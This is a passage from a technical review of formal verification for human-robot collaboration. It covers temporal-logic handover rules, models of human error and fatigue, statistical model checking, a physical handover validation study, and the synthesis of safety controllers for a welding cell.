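The experiment shows that a person's behavior in the first handover is a poor predictor of their behavior in the eighth. These numbers do not show that people became bolder, because the measure counts a switch from pulling to holding the same as the reverse. Practice may also not have been the only cause of the changes, because the robot varied how fully it explained its failures from round to round.

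People may take more risks around a robot that performs well. In the warehouse, everyone Adriaensen and colleagues interviewed trusted the robots to keep a safe distance, even when people moved suddenly, and nobody could recall a collision. The trust seems justified, but people who expect a robot to stop have less reason to stay clear of it. A proof that assumes cautious workers could therefore become less reliable as they gain confidence in the robot.

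### Differences between people

*A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (Khanna, Björkman and Smith, 2023) measures how much people differ in a very simple task. Thirteen pairs of people passed a baton with force sensors back and forth across a table 8,672 times in all. The researchers measured the transfer time from the receiver's first contact to the giver's final release.

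With the ordinary 0.8-kilogram baton, the average transfer took 399 milliseconds for the fastest pair and 582 for the slowest. Each pair also varied from one handover to the next, with standard deviations between 127 and 208 milliseconds. Adding a kilogram slowed one pair from 474 to 654 milliseconds, but another only from 415 to 431. When givers closed their eyes, which made them similar to a robot with force sensors but no camera, transfers took significantly longer for ten of the 13 pairs.

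The participants were between 14 and 28 years old, and 22 of the 26 were male. A factory's workforce is usually more varied, and some workers wear gloves, so the spread there is probably larger.

Variation is easier to handle than vagueness, because an engineer can measure it and design for the slowest or fastest person. However, the resulting robot is too cautious for most people. In 2014, Eder and colleagues suggested calibrating the robot to its operator before work begins. The guarantee then covers only that operator, so the system also has to identify who is using it. Sometimes a single model of people is enough. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of driver-assistance systems, which recommend a break when a driver stares or hardly moves their eyes, since these are signs of sleepiness in everyone.

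### Formalising a handover

The timing of a handover is hard to specify formally, even though "release the part when the worker has a firm grip" sounds precise enough. Releasing the object too early can make it fall, while releasing it too late makes the giver and receiver pull against each other (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020, *Object Handovers*).

The formula has to refer to measurements and deadlines, which signal temporal logic can express. *A Signal Temporal Logic Planner for Ergonomic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) explains that this logic describes how real-valued signals behave over time. Its basic statements compare a signal with a threshold, and its operators can include time limits. For example, F[0, 0.5] open means that the gripper is open at some moment within the next half second.

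Kshirsagar, Kress-Gazit and Hoffman, in *Specifying and Synthesizing Human-Robot Handovers*, wrote the phases of a handover in this logic and used software to generate the robot's motion from the formulas. The arm can't measure the worker's grip directly. For robots with a force sensor, they use the load share α instead, which is the fraction of the part's weight that the robot carries. It is 1 before the worker touches the part and 0 once the worker carries it alone. The part counts as shared when α lies between two thresholds. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.8 and a deadline of half a second, all chosen here for illustration, their release rule becomes

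G (shared → F[0, 0.5] open), where shared means 0.1 < α ≤ 0.8.

Half a second is a realistic length for a handover, since *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023) cites it as the average between two people.

This rule requires the gripper to open when the part is shared, but it doesn't forbid opening at other times. A robot that drops every part before the worker arrives satisfies it. The software of Kshirsagar and colleagues prefers the least movement, so it has no reason to open the gripper early, but the formula would allow it. A second rule closes the gap:

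G (α > 0.8 → (closed W shared)).

Here *p* W *q* means that *p* holds until *q* becomes true, or forever if *q* never does. In words, while the robot carries nearly all the weight, the gripper must stay closed until the worker takes a share. The table applies both rules to six ordinary situations.

| Situation | Load share α | What the rules require | What a careful person would do |
|---|---|---|---|
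| Worker grips the part firmly and waits | near 1 | keep hold | let go |
| Worker grips the part and pulls it sideways | near 1 | keep hold | let go |
| Worker steadies the part from below with a flat palm | 0.5 | let go | keep hold |
| One end of the part rests on the bench | 0.5 | let go | keep hold |
| Worker takes a knife by the blade | 0.5 | let go | keep hold and turn the knife around |
| Worker's forearm briefly bumps the part upwards | 0.7, then 1 | let go and keep hold | keep hold |

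The situation in the first row is common. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, at least 27 of the 68 novices held an object without pulling enough at some point. The robot measured pull instead of load share, but the same problem arose, and a ten-second timer ended the wait. In the workcell, such a timer would violate the second rule, because the gripper would open while α was still near 1. The timer did no harm in the experiment because the gripper had a large base that kept the object from falling, but neither rule includes such a base as a condition.

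The bump in the last row makes the two rules contradict each other. When α falls to 0.7, the first rule requires the gripper to open within half a second. When the forearm moves away, α returns to 1 and the second rule requires the gripper to stay closed. No motion satisfies both rules unless the gripper opens during the bump. The software of Kshirsagar and colleagues stops the robot when it finds no motion that satisfies its formulas.

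An engineer could require the worker to share the load for a while before the robot responds:

G (G[0, 0.2] shared → F[0.2, 0.7] open).

This filters out bumps shorter than 0.2 seconds. It may also delay a handover by 0.2 seconds, which is noticeable when the whole exchange normally takes about 0.5 seconds. It doesn't help with the flat palm or the bench, where α stays at 0.5.

The bench causes a problem because the definition of "shared" doesn't include the worker's hand. For robots without a force sensor, Kshirsagar and colleagues give another definition, which requires the hand to be close to the part, with the fingers as far apart as the part is wide. Under this definition, a hand hovering next to the part with its fingers that far apart would count as holding it.

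More sensors and conditions would fix some of these cases, and researchers have also trained software to recognise a grip. Ortenzi and colleagues describe a system that learned to distinguish pulls, pushes, accidental bumps and holds. *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* describes a neural network that used forces and torques from human handovers to learn when people begin to let go. When a robot used the network to time its release, 95% of participants ranked this method as the most natural. The network probably comes closer to what people mean by a firm grip than any threshold on α. But if the specification defined "firm grip" as the output of this learned component, a proof that the gripper opens only when the network detects a firm grip would not show that the worker has one.

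### What researchers have formalised

Kshirsagar and colleagues specified eight handover behaviours. The robot can give or receive, start moving before or after the person reaches out, and go to a fixed place or towards the person's hand. They tested only the reaching phase, in simulation, and did not test their release rule. Their results still show that such formulas can be useful without defining a grip. Using recorded human handovers, they checked how often the robot could reach the hand in time. With a speed limit of 1 metre per second, it could meet a one-second deadline for only 14.3% of the movements, but a two-second deadline for 91.4%. At half a metre per second, it needed four seconds to reach a similar rate, 97.1%. A planner could use these figures to estimate how much time a lower speed limit would add.

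The guarantee holds only if the person's hand stays within the robot's reach, and the robot meets its deadlines only as long as the person's behaviour allows it. The formulas also leave out collisions with obstacles, although the researchers show how to add a rule for them.

*STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Silano, Afifi and colleagues, uses the same logic for a drone that works with people. Its specification covers safety, timing and human preferences, especially comfort and ergonomics. Kress-Gazit and colleagues list further work on norms in conversation-like interactions, socially acceptable navigation and monitors for handovers, but they found very few formal specifications of how robots should interact with people.

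Social norms are hard to formalise because they have exceptions that people rarely mention. One norm that Kress-Gazit and colleagues discuss is not to interrupt a speaker. In symbols, this might be

G (person speaking → ¬robot speaking).

This formula forbids the robot from shouting a warning when a shelf is about to fall on the speaker. An exception for danger would fix that, but someone would have to define danger. Another norm, to say only what is true and relevant, requires a test for relevance, which no sensor provides. Norms also differ in importance. Stepping too close to someone is a small lapse, while dropping an object that robot and person are carrying together may damage the working relationship for a long time. An ordinary temporal-logic formula does not distinguish between these violations by severity, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues call for specifications that rank failures.

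### Is a limit on human motion enough?

An engineer might reply that physical safety does not require a specification of work practices. A robot has to account for how fast a person can move, but not for why a worker reaches out or whether the worker is tired, careless or new to the job. The formula for the protective separation distance uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and no information about intentions, so it applies whether or not workers follow the procedure.

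This reply is right for an arm that moves through open space near a person its sensors can see. It also removes much of the difficulty caused by adaptation and variation, as long as the speed limit holds for everyone. The warehouse robots offer some support, since they stopped for people without any model of what those people were doing, and none of the interviewees knew of a collision.

The reply works less well once contact is allowed. Most analyses of contact limits assume that the person does not actively move into a harmful contact. Since people are able to do this, the assumption is about what they choose to do. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second towards the blunt arm in the earlier example exceeds the contact limit even when the arm barely moves. A limit that covered everything people can do would therefore rule out contact with any moving arm of this kind.

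Cramped workplaces are another problem. *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) analyses a heavy arm on a mobile base that helps an operator drill into concrete. The operator stands between the robot and the concrete, so if the base had to keep the full separation distance, it could never move while the operator was in position. Its designers gave it three modes: it drives by itself between tasks, stands still while the operator guides the arm to pick something up, and follows the operator sideways during drilling. Safety then depends partly on the operator knowing which mode is active, since someone who thinks the base will stand still may put a foot in its path. The paper cites earlier work on automation in which operators misunderstood the current mode. An engineer who wants to cover such mistakes needs a model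 of human error as well as a speed limit.

A speed limit also doesn't determine when the robot should release a part. However slowly the worker moves, a one-kilogram part will fall if the gripper opens before anyone is holding it. The limit doesn't cover changes people make to the robot's surroundings either, such as moving racks or opening doors. Engineers can extend the idea by assuming that any door may be open and any rack may have moved. For the warehouse robot, that would have meant adding a sensor that detects stairs, which seems a better safeguard than a rule about doors. Each extension makes the proof depend less on people following procedures, but requires better sensors or more cautious motion.

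Finally, assuming a limit on what people can do helps prove only safety properties. To prove that the robot eventually delivers a part, an engineer still has to assume that the worker will clear the path and take the part, and so must again predict how people work. Some of the Danish companies found that a cobot was worthwhile only if it ran faster than was safe near people, so they had to install barriers, or sensors that stopped it when someone came close.

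## How can a person be represented in a model that a computer checks?

The three-zone model of the workcell represents the worker by one variable, whose value is "away", "near" or "within reach". This is enough to check whether the arm stops in time, but not to check what happens when the worker inspects a part too early or forgets which mode the robot is in, because the model doesn't include inspections or the worker's memory. Adding them makes the model more realistic but gives the computer much more to search.

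### Cognitive, task-based and probabilistic models

Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, reviewed the available models of people and sorted them into three overlapping groups.

A cognitive model computes a person's next decision from what they perceive and know. Two well-known examples, SOAR and ACT-R, are programs that simulate memory and reasoning. They can explain why someone makes a mistake, for instance by trusting a robot too much, but neither has a formal definition that a verification tool can read. A specialist therefore has to translate the model and then simplify it to keep the tool's search manageable. SOAR also allows only one operation at a time, so a simulated worker could not signal to the robot while walking towards it.

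Programmable User Models, another cognitive approach, represent the machine separately from the user's understanding of it. This would suit the drilling robot from the previous section, whose operator may think the base will stand still when it is about to move. The model could contain two variables, the robot's actual mode and the mode the operator believes it is in, and the computer could search for a run in which they differ while the operator's foot is in the base's path. Researchers have written formal versions of these models, but they simplified each one for a single application.

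A task-based model, which Askarpour calls task-analytic, breaks a description of the job into single actions and produces the orders in which people may carry them out. For the workcell, "fit the part" might become "take the part", "place it in the housing" and "drive the screws". Such a model resembles how engineers plan work, but a slight change to the job may require a new model. It also describes the job as people should do it, so it would have missed the press operator who unknowingly jiggled the part. Reusable patterns exist for the missions of mobile robots, but *Plenty to FRET About* notes that they do not explicitly include the human team member.

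A probabilistic model uses data to assign a probability to each thing the person might do next. An engineer could use it to decide that a hazard is too rare to justify an expensive safeguard. Suitable data is hard to find. Askarpour points out that positions from phones and cameras show a person crossing a room but not handing an object to a gripper. *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification* (Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues, 2018) reports that several researchers who combined cognitive models with probabilities had no real data and made up their own.

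Askarpour's summary table has 32 rows, each covering one model or a few similar ones. It marks three rows as compatible with human-robot collaboration and 11 more as possibly compatible. Many of the remaining models come from fields such as air traffic control or interface design, where the machine cannot hit its user. Only one of the three compatible rows has a formal definition, and that model is by Askarpour and colleagues, so the rating is not entirely independent. Askarpour recommends combining task-based and probabilistic models and including human error. The model can treat the reasoning behind an action as a black box, because only the action itself can put a person in the robot's path.

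### A shared workspace in temporal logic

The compatible model belongs to a method called SAFER-HRC. An engineer describes the workspace in TRIO, a temporal logic that counts time units. Its basic operator, Dist(*p*, *d*), means that *p* holds exactly *d* time units from now. Other operators build on it, including Alw, which means "always". Vicentini and colleagues give this example:

Alw(leave_home → Dist(at_target, 3))

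Whenever the robot leaves its home position, it is at its target three time units later. The description of a workspace has four parts:

- The layout divides the space into regions and marks those where the robot could strike a person or clamp a body part.
- The robot consists of a few parts, such as two arm links and a gripper, each with a position in the layout.
- The operator consists of body areas, such as head, waist and arms, which also have positions.
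- The task is a set of actions. Each belongs to the operator or the robot and has conditions for starting and finishing.

At any moment, each action is in one of seven states. For example, the action "drive the screw" is *not started* until the part is in place. It is then *waiting* until the operator begins, and *executing* while the operator works. If a protective measure such as a speed limit is also active, the state is *safe executing*. The action is on *hold* if the operator has asked for a pause, and *done* when the screw is tight. It is in the *exit* state if the model has aborted the task because of a high risk.

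Only human actions have a waiting state, because a robot starts as soon as the conditions hold, but a person decides when to start. Two variables, opStarts and opStops, represent the operator's decisions, and the search can make either true at any moment. It therefore covers every choice the operator could make, without estimating how likely each one is.

The model also assigns a risk of 0, 1 or 2 to each combination of robot part, body area and place. The safety property for each combination is

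Alw(risk = 2 → (measure active ∧ WithinF(risk < 2, α))).

The property requires that whenever the risk is high, a protective measure is active and the risk decreases within α time units. A tool called Zot searches for a run that fits the description but violates the property. If it finds one, it displays the run as a series of snapshots, and the engineer adds or tightens a measure and repeats the search. Vicentini and colleagues leave the choice of measure to a human assessor.

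### Human error in the model

The original method covered only operators who follow their instructions. *Formal Model of Human Erroneous Behavior for Safety Analysis in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2019) extended it to operators' errors of time, space and goal.

The time errors come from a classification by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who described errors by how they look from outside. He called these outward forms phenotypes. The simple ones are repeating, omitting, reversing or replacing an action, doing it too early or too late, inserting an action from elsewhere in the task, and intruding with an unrelated one. Askarpour and colleagues merged some of them, since an operator who reverses two actions does one early and the other late. Six remain:

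- **Omission:** the action has waited for at least Δ time units, and the operator never starts it.
- **Delay:** the operator starts the action after it has waited for Δ time units.
- **Early start:** the operator starts before the starting conditions hold, or opStarts ∧ ¬preconditions.
- **Early end:** the operator stops before finishing, or opStops ∧ ¬postconditions.
- **Repetition:** the operator starts a finished action again or carries on after it is complete.
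- **Intrusion:** the operator starts an action that belongs to a different task.

The timeout Δ allows Zot to check for omission. Zot examines only runs of limited length, so without a timeout it could not distinguish an operator who has forgotten an action from one who would have started it just after the run ended.

A space error occurs when the operator is in the wrong place during an action, for example closer to the robot than the instructions allow. It also occurs when an action goes on hold although the operator did not ask for a pause. A goal error is an action done at the right time and place but badly, such as leaving a screw loose. The search can introduce a goal error at any time, but at most one every five time units.

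### What the search found

Askarpour and colleagues tried the method on two workspaces. In the first, a robot takes workpieces from a bin to the pallet of a carving machine, where an operator screws them down and inspects them. The model represents three parts of the robot and three areas of the operator's body. It omits the legs because the robot's arm cannot reach below its platform.

In the second, an arm on a mobile base moves between four stations, and two operators can swap places and tasks. This model adds the robot's base and the operators' legs. It divides the floor into 23 regions with three height layers each, which gives 69 places. For each operator, the safety property therefore covers up to 4 × 4 × 69 = 1,104 combinations of robot part, body area and place.

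Zot searched runs of up to 40 time units for the first workspace and 60 for the second. Each experiment took between 320 and 480 seconds on a desktop computer and used at most 232 megabytes of memory.

In the first workspace, the robot could clamp an operator who wandered into its area or strike one who inspected a workpiece while the arm was approaching. Askarpour and colleagues call the inspection an intrusion, but inspection is part of the task, so by their own definitions it is an early start. In the second workspace, an operator who repeated an inspection while the robot was retracting could get their head or arm caught between the robot and the fixture.

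Another run shows how an error can cause harm later. An operator stops the mobile robot to inspect a pallet. At time 3, while still walking to the pallet, the operator tells the robot to resume. The arm advances, and at time 8 it could hit the operator's head or arms. A model that assumes the operator always follows instructions would not contain this run.

Limits on speed and force kept the risk below 2 in the cases with protective measures. In the model, however, these measures respond directly to the risk value, whereas a real robot can respond only after a sensor detects the person. It is also unclear whether the method finds more hazards than an experienced assessor would. Askarpour and colleagues had asked three teams to analyse a scenario by hand, but had not yet compared the teams' results with the method's.

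### Why the number of errors needs a limit

Errors quickly multiply the number of possible runs. Suppose the worker and the robot each have four actions to do in a fixed order, and neither has to wait for the other. The worker's actions can fill any four of the eight slots in a run, which gives 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 orderings.

The worker might also skip an action or do it twice in a row. If they skip one, seven slots remain, with 35 possible orderings. They can skip any of four actions, which adds 140 orderings. If they repeat one, there are nine slots and 126 orderings, and they can repeat any of the four, which adds 504. Allowing a single error therefore raises the total from 70 to 714. The table continues the count and repeats it for a task with ten actions each.

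| Errors allowed | 4 worker and 4 robot actions | 10 worker and 10 robot actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 184,756 |
| 1 | 714 | 4.6 million |
| 2 | 2,904 | 52 million |
| 3 | 6,176 | 352 million |
| 4 | 7,992 | 1.6 billion |
| No limit | 7,992 | 32 billion |

This count includes only two kinds of error and lets each action go wrong only once. In practice, starting conditions rule out many orderings, and verification tools don't go through the rest one by one. Many orderings also pass through the same states. Without errors, the 70 orderings share 25 states, because a state depends only on how many actions each side has finished.

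But everything else the model has to track multiplies the number of states. An error counter that runs from 0 to 4 can multiply it by five, and the worker's position can multiply it by the number of regions. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2016) describes a model of one person and one robot on an 8 × 8 grid. Their positions alone allow 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations, but the full model had 16 million states. Building it took more than 20 hours, and analysing it took another three.

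Askarpour and colleagues therefore allowed at most four errors in a task of about twenty actions, which they considered reasonable for an average operator. Errors that began at the same moment counted as one.

The limit removes runs from the search but adds none, so any hazard that Zot finds also exists in the model without the limit. If Zot finds no hazard, the result holds only for runs of the length it searched in which the operator makes no more than four errors. The guarantee should list both conditions as assumptions, along with the braking time and the camera error.

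How often an operator would exceed the limit of four errors depends on their error rate. Suppose each of twenty actions goes wrong independently with the same probability. At 1% per action, more than four errors occur in about one run in 730,000. At 5%, they occur in about one run in 390, so a cell that repeats the task 100 times a day would fall outside the guarantee roughly every four days. At 10%, they occur in one run in 23. Real errors are probably not independent, since a tired operator is likely to make several in a row.

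The method allows a different limit on errors for each operator, based on expertise, attention and vigour. An operator who rates highly on all three gets a limit of zero, which assumes that such an operator never makes mistakes. The general limit of four seems safer. Each of the hazards described above needed only one error, so a limit of four leaves some margin, although it could still miss a hazard that needs five.

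### Estimating probabilities from simulated runs

SAFER-HRC treats a likely error, such as forgetting a screw, the same as an unlikely series of errors, as long as both stay within the limit. Askarpour and colleagues named adding probabilities as the next step. Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications*, use probabilities to study mobile robots that guide patients, follow doctors and fetch equipment.

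Their technique, statistical model checking, simulates the model many times with random choices and counts how often the property holds, instead of searching every run. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, adopted the technique because it lessens the explosion in the number of states.

The simulated person is either standing or walking, and their fatigue *F* changes continuously between 0 (fully rested) and 1 (exhausted). If *F₀* is the fatigue at the start of a phase and *t* is the time since then, the equations are

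F = 1 − (1 − F₀)·e^(−λt) while walking, and

F = F₀·e^(−ρt) while resting.

With λ = 0.005 and ρ = 0.01 per second, chosen here for illustration, a rested person who walks for a minute reaches a fatigue of 0.26, which falls to 0.14 after a minute's rest. Whenever the person starts or stops walking, the simulation draws a new λ or ρ from a normal distribution that depends on a profile such as "young and healthy" or "elderly and sick". If fatigue gets too high, the software that directs the mission tells the person to rest. If it reaches 1, the mission fails.

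*A Learning Based Optimal Human Robot Collaboration with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) represents human state more coarsely, with a few levels of fatigue and trust. Each action has a fixed probability of raising fatigue by one level, and trust is more likely to rise when the robot performs well. A few levels add far fewer states to a model than a continuous quantity, but they cannot show how fatigue builds up during a walk.

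Lestingi and colleagues also model what they call free will. The person follows each instruction with a set probability and otherwise ignores it. The simulation also draws a random number at regular intervals, and if the number is high enough, the person starts or stops walking without being instructed to.

Each simulated run either completes the mission within a time limit or does not. The tool UPPAAL uses these results to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability of success, and it stops simulating when the interval extends no more than 0.05 either side of its midpoint. The number of runs needed depends on the results. If the true probability of success were 0.90, the first 29 runs would all succeed with probability 0.90²⁹, or about 4.7%. If they do all succeed, UPPAAL can therefore exclude probabilities below 0.90 and report 0.95 ± 0.05. When about half the runs succeed,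 it needs nearly 400 runs.

The table shows the results for one mission, in which a robot leads a young, healthy person from an office to a cupboard.

| Time limit (seconds) | Predicted probability of success | Simulated runs | Observed in 110 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.950 ± 0.05 | 29 | 0.950 ± 0.05 |
| 53 | 0.859 ± 0.05 | 199 | 0.865 ± 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.812 ± 0.05 | 250 | 0.800 ± 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.433 ± 0.05 | 395 | 0.500 ± 0.10 |
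| 34 | 0.239 ± 0.05 | 296 | 0.252 ± 0.08 |

The predictions agree well with the observations. Across three missions and 337 trials, the largest gap in the probability of success was the 6.7 percentage points at 40 seconds. The largest error for fatigue was 8.6%. But while a real robot drove through a university building, the people it reacted to were virtual, and their behaviour came from software generated from the same model. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore do not prove that the model describes people accurately. The results do support the model's description of the robot, its battery and the communication between the parts.

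The method can still help a designer compare plans. In a longer mission with two doctors and two patients, the model predicted that an elderly, sick patient would reach an average peak fatigue of 0.60. When Lestingi and colleagues changed the order so that the robot fetched this patient first, the patient had longer to rest before seeing the doctor, and the predicted peak fell to 0.38.

For injuries, an interval of 0.95 ± 0.05 would be far too wide, because it allows one run in ten to end badly. To show with the same confidence that a hazard occurs in fewer than one run in a million, about three million simulated runs must finish without it. An exhaustive search such as Zot's can find a hazard within its limits, however unlikely the hazard is.

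*Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios* (Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues, 2023) combines the two lines of work by adding error phenotypes to the simulated people. A designer gives each person a profile, such as "inexperienced" or "inattentive", which determines how likely each error is. Comparing profiles shows which errors threaten a mission most, but the predicted probabilities are only as accurate as the error rates the designer chooses.

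Researchers in other fields have found ways to estimate such rates. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes two studies. One, on insulin pumps, extracted typical patterns of patient behaviour from clinical data. The other, on a pharmacy's procedures, converted experts' estimates of environmental and cognitive factors into error rates.

### Models learned from data

A model can also be learned from recordings of people. In *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior*, Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi note that a model written by hand usually leaves out some of what people do. Their algorithm builds a new model from data recorded during a mission, and the designer repeats the analysis with the new model. The algorithm classifies activities by their effect on fatigue, so it can distinguish walking from standing but not speaking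 from eating.

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) use learning to address one of Askarpour's objections, that cognitive models are too large to verify. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, they compress an ACT-R model of a driver following another car into a small model.

The learning algorithm feeds the simulated driver a sequence of following distances, measured in seconds and rounded to four levels, and records how the driver accelerates or brakes. If two sequences always lead to the same responses afterwards, the algorithm treats them as one state. It then tests the learned model on random sequences and refines it wherever it disagrees with the simulated driver. The final model had only 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and level.

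Hajnorouzi and colleagues then used a synthesis tool to produce a controller that normally leaves the driver alone, gives a hint when the risk is low and brakes when it is high. The tool guarantees that the car never overtakes the one in front before reaching its destination, as long as the driver behaves like the 13-state model.

That is a strong condition, because ACT-R can produce behaviour that no finite model captures exactly, and random tests may miss rare responses. The learned driver also reacts in only one way to any given sequence, while the operator in SAFER-HRC can do many things in the same situation. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose running the controller with the full ACT-R model, which is still a simulated driver, and learning again from any failures. They had not yet applied this loop in their case study.

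Markov decision processes combine free choices with probabilities. In each state, someone chooses an action, and the model gives a probability for each possible next state. A tool can calculate the highest and lowest probability of success over all choices. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to missions that people and robots share.

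Writing such a model is difficult because descriptions of human behaviour usually come as text, images or video, while the model must be written in exact symbols. *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (2025) uses language models and logic programming to automate the translation. This could save a lot of work, but the language model cannot translate operator habits that the description leaves out.

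Real data can also come from the wrong setting. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses a model of people learned from recordings of pedestrians with no robot present. Such recordings cannot show how people change their behaviour around a robot. Most of the novices in the handover experiment changed theirs within a single session.

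## How is a proof about a model tied to the real robot?

Formal verification proves requirements about a model of the robot. If everything the real robot cell can do is also possible in the model, then a requirement proved for the model, such as "the moving arm never touches the worker", also holds for the real cell, because any real violation would also appear in the model. A requirement that something must be possible, such as the operator always being able to restart the cell, may hold in the model but fail in the real cell, because the model may include a restart that the real control panel doesn't offer. Probabilities calculated from the model apply to the real cell only if the rates in the model match the real ones.

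Nobody can prove that a model includes everything a real cell can do, because the cell is not a mathematical object. Researchers have instead compared models with physical trials, generated control software from the model, run the verified definitions directly as software, and checked recorded motion against the model's bounds.

### One handover, tested in three ways

In *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2019) examined a handover by BERT 2, a humanoid upper body built for research. The handover is one step in assembling a table with a person. BERT 2 holds out an object, and the person is supposed to look at it and pull gently. A motion-tracking system estimates whether the person is looking at the object and has a hand on it, and the robot detects the pull from small movements of its fingers. If all three checks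 succeed in time, the robot lets go, and otherwise it keeps hold of the object.

The main requirement was a success rate of at least 95% for use in a factory, or 60% for a research laboratory. Webster and colleagues first calculated the rate with PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities. Their model contained a person who did everything right and three sensors, each with a guessed accuracy of 95%. The calculated success rate was 99.9995%.

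They then ran the robot's actual control code in a physics simulator, where only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The simulated robot kept dropping the object, a failure the PRISM model left out.

To see which figure was closer, the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times with nobody taking it, and it dropped the object three times. Ten volunteers then took the object from the robot ten times each, and 88 of these 100 handovers succeeded. In the other 12, the robot dropped the object twice, failed to detect a gentle pull seven times, and lost track of the object's position three times.

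Handovers had failed too often in the simulator because some of its physical values were placeholders. Webster and colleagues replaced these values and added the tracking fault. They also used trial and error to lower the simulated person's weakest pull from 5 newtons to 1, so that the robot missed about as many pulls as in the trials. Of the next 500 simulated handovers, 87.8% succeeded.

The error in the PRISM model was harder to find. Replacing the guessed sensor rates with measured ones left the result at almost 100%. In the model, each sensor could take repeated readings until all three checks succeeded or 100 seconds had passed, and each reading had an independent chance of being right. But the measured failure rates were per handover. Someone who pulls too gently probably keeps pulling too gently, so repeated readings help much less than they did in the model. Once each sensor could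 take only one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. The corrected model was also smaller, with about 15,600 states instead of 43,000.

Two more failures brought the figure down to 88.0%: a 2% chance of dropping the object and a 0.2% chance of a software crash. The final result is simply the product of four probabilities:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

These are the chances that the robot detects the pull, that it locates the object, that it keeps its grip, and that its software doesn't crash.

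The three methods now gave 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0%, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the first three factors in the product come from the same trials that produced the 88%. PRISM could hardly have produced a different figure, and Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the trials alone would have produced a similar one. The agreement is also closer than the data can support, since 88 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 93%. Predicting the success rate for a new group of people before measuring it would be a stronger test.

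The comparison was more useful for finding mistakes. The crash, for example, occurred once in 500 simulated handovers, when the robot's motion planner didn't respond in time and the control code couldn't handle that. If the real robot crashes equally often, there is an 82% chance that 100 physical trials would include no crash.

### Requirements on which the methods disagree

Webster and colleagues also checked seven other requirements, but for these they did not repeat the process until the results agreed. The table shows the probability from PRISM and how many of the tests that covered the requirement passed.

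| Requirement | PRISM | Simulation | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The handover succeeds | 88.0% | 439 of 500 | 88 of 100 |
| 2. The robot keeps hold if the person isn't ready | 100% | 53 of 53 | never tested |
| 3. The robot hands over if the person is ready | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| 4. The robot decides within a time limit | 100% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| 5. The robot releases, refuses or times out | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
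| 6. The hand doesn't close when the person is too close | not modelled | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| 7. The robot starts at restricted speed | not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| 8. Within 10 cm of the person, the hand stays below 250 mm/s | not modelled | never tested | 90 of 90 |

(For requirement 7, the paper's text gives 78 failures, but its table of results gives 78 passes and 20 failures.)

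Requirement 3 received a perfect score in simulation because the simulator's test counted a person as ready when the sensors reported that they were. The test therefore checked the robot's decisions but did not account for sensor errors, which caused all ten failures in the physical trials.

Requirement 2 matters more for safety, because a robot that lets go too early drops the object. The volunteers had practised and were ready every time, so the trials could not measure how often the sensors mistake an unready person for a ready one. Webster and colleagues set this rate to zero in the final PRISM model because they had observed no such mistakes, so the 100% result depends on an unmeasured rate.

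For requirement 8, the simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot, although real people often did. The PRISM model contained no distances or speeds. Adding them would have made the model larger and perhaps too slow to check.

These figures apply to trained users who want the handover to succeed. Eight of the ten volunteers had experience in robotics, and each practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. Novices would probably do worse, since many in the shelf-filling experiment held an object without pulling hard enough.

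### Generating a controller from a risk model

Webster and colleagues built models of a finished controller, but an engineer can also derive the controller from a model. Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues did this in *Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration* (2022) for a welding cell based on one at a British company. An operator and a robot arm exchange workpieces at a shared bench, and the arm carries the workpieces to a spot welder and back. A light barrier detects anyone reaching across the bench, and a laser scanner detects anyone approaching the welder.

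Their method has five steps:

1. The engineer describes what the operator, the arm and the welder can do as a Markov decision process, which combines free choices with probabilities.
2. The engineer lists the hazards. Each hazard can be inactive, active or mitigated, or it can end in an accident.
3. The engineer adds possible responses. If the operator gets close to the running welder, for instance, the controller can switch off the welder, stop the arm and ask the operator to leave. It also needs a way to resume work afterwards.
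4. Software searches the possible combinations of responses for good compromises between risk, productivity and nuisance to the operator.
5. The engineer picks one of these controllers, and software translates it into a program.

The model also needs probabilities for human error and equipment faults. Gleirscher and colleagues assumed, for example, that the operator knowingly enters the running cell 10% of the time and that the scanner misses 5% of entries. In their model, if the controller misses the hazard at the welder or reacts too late, an accident follows 20% of the time.

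The table compares three of the possible controllers with a cell that has none. Productivity and risk are in the model's own units.

| Response to the operator | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No safety controller | 64.2 | 291 |
| Limit force at the bench; monitor speed and distance inside the cell | 51.4 | 68 |
| Limit force at the bench; stop if someone enters the cell | 44.8 | 9 |
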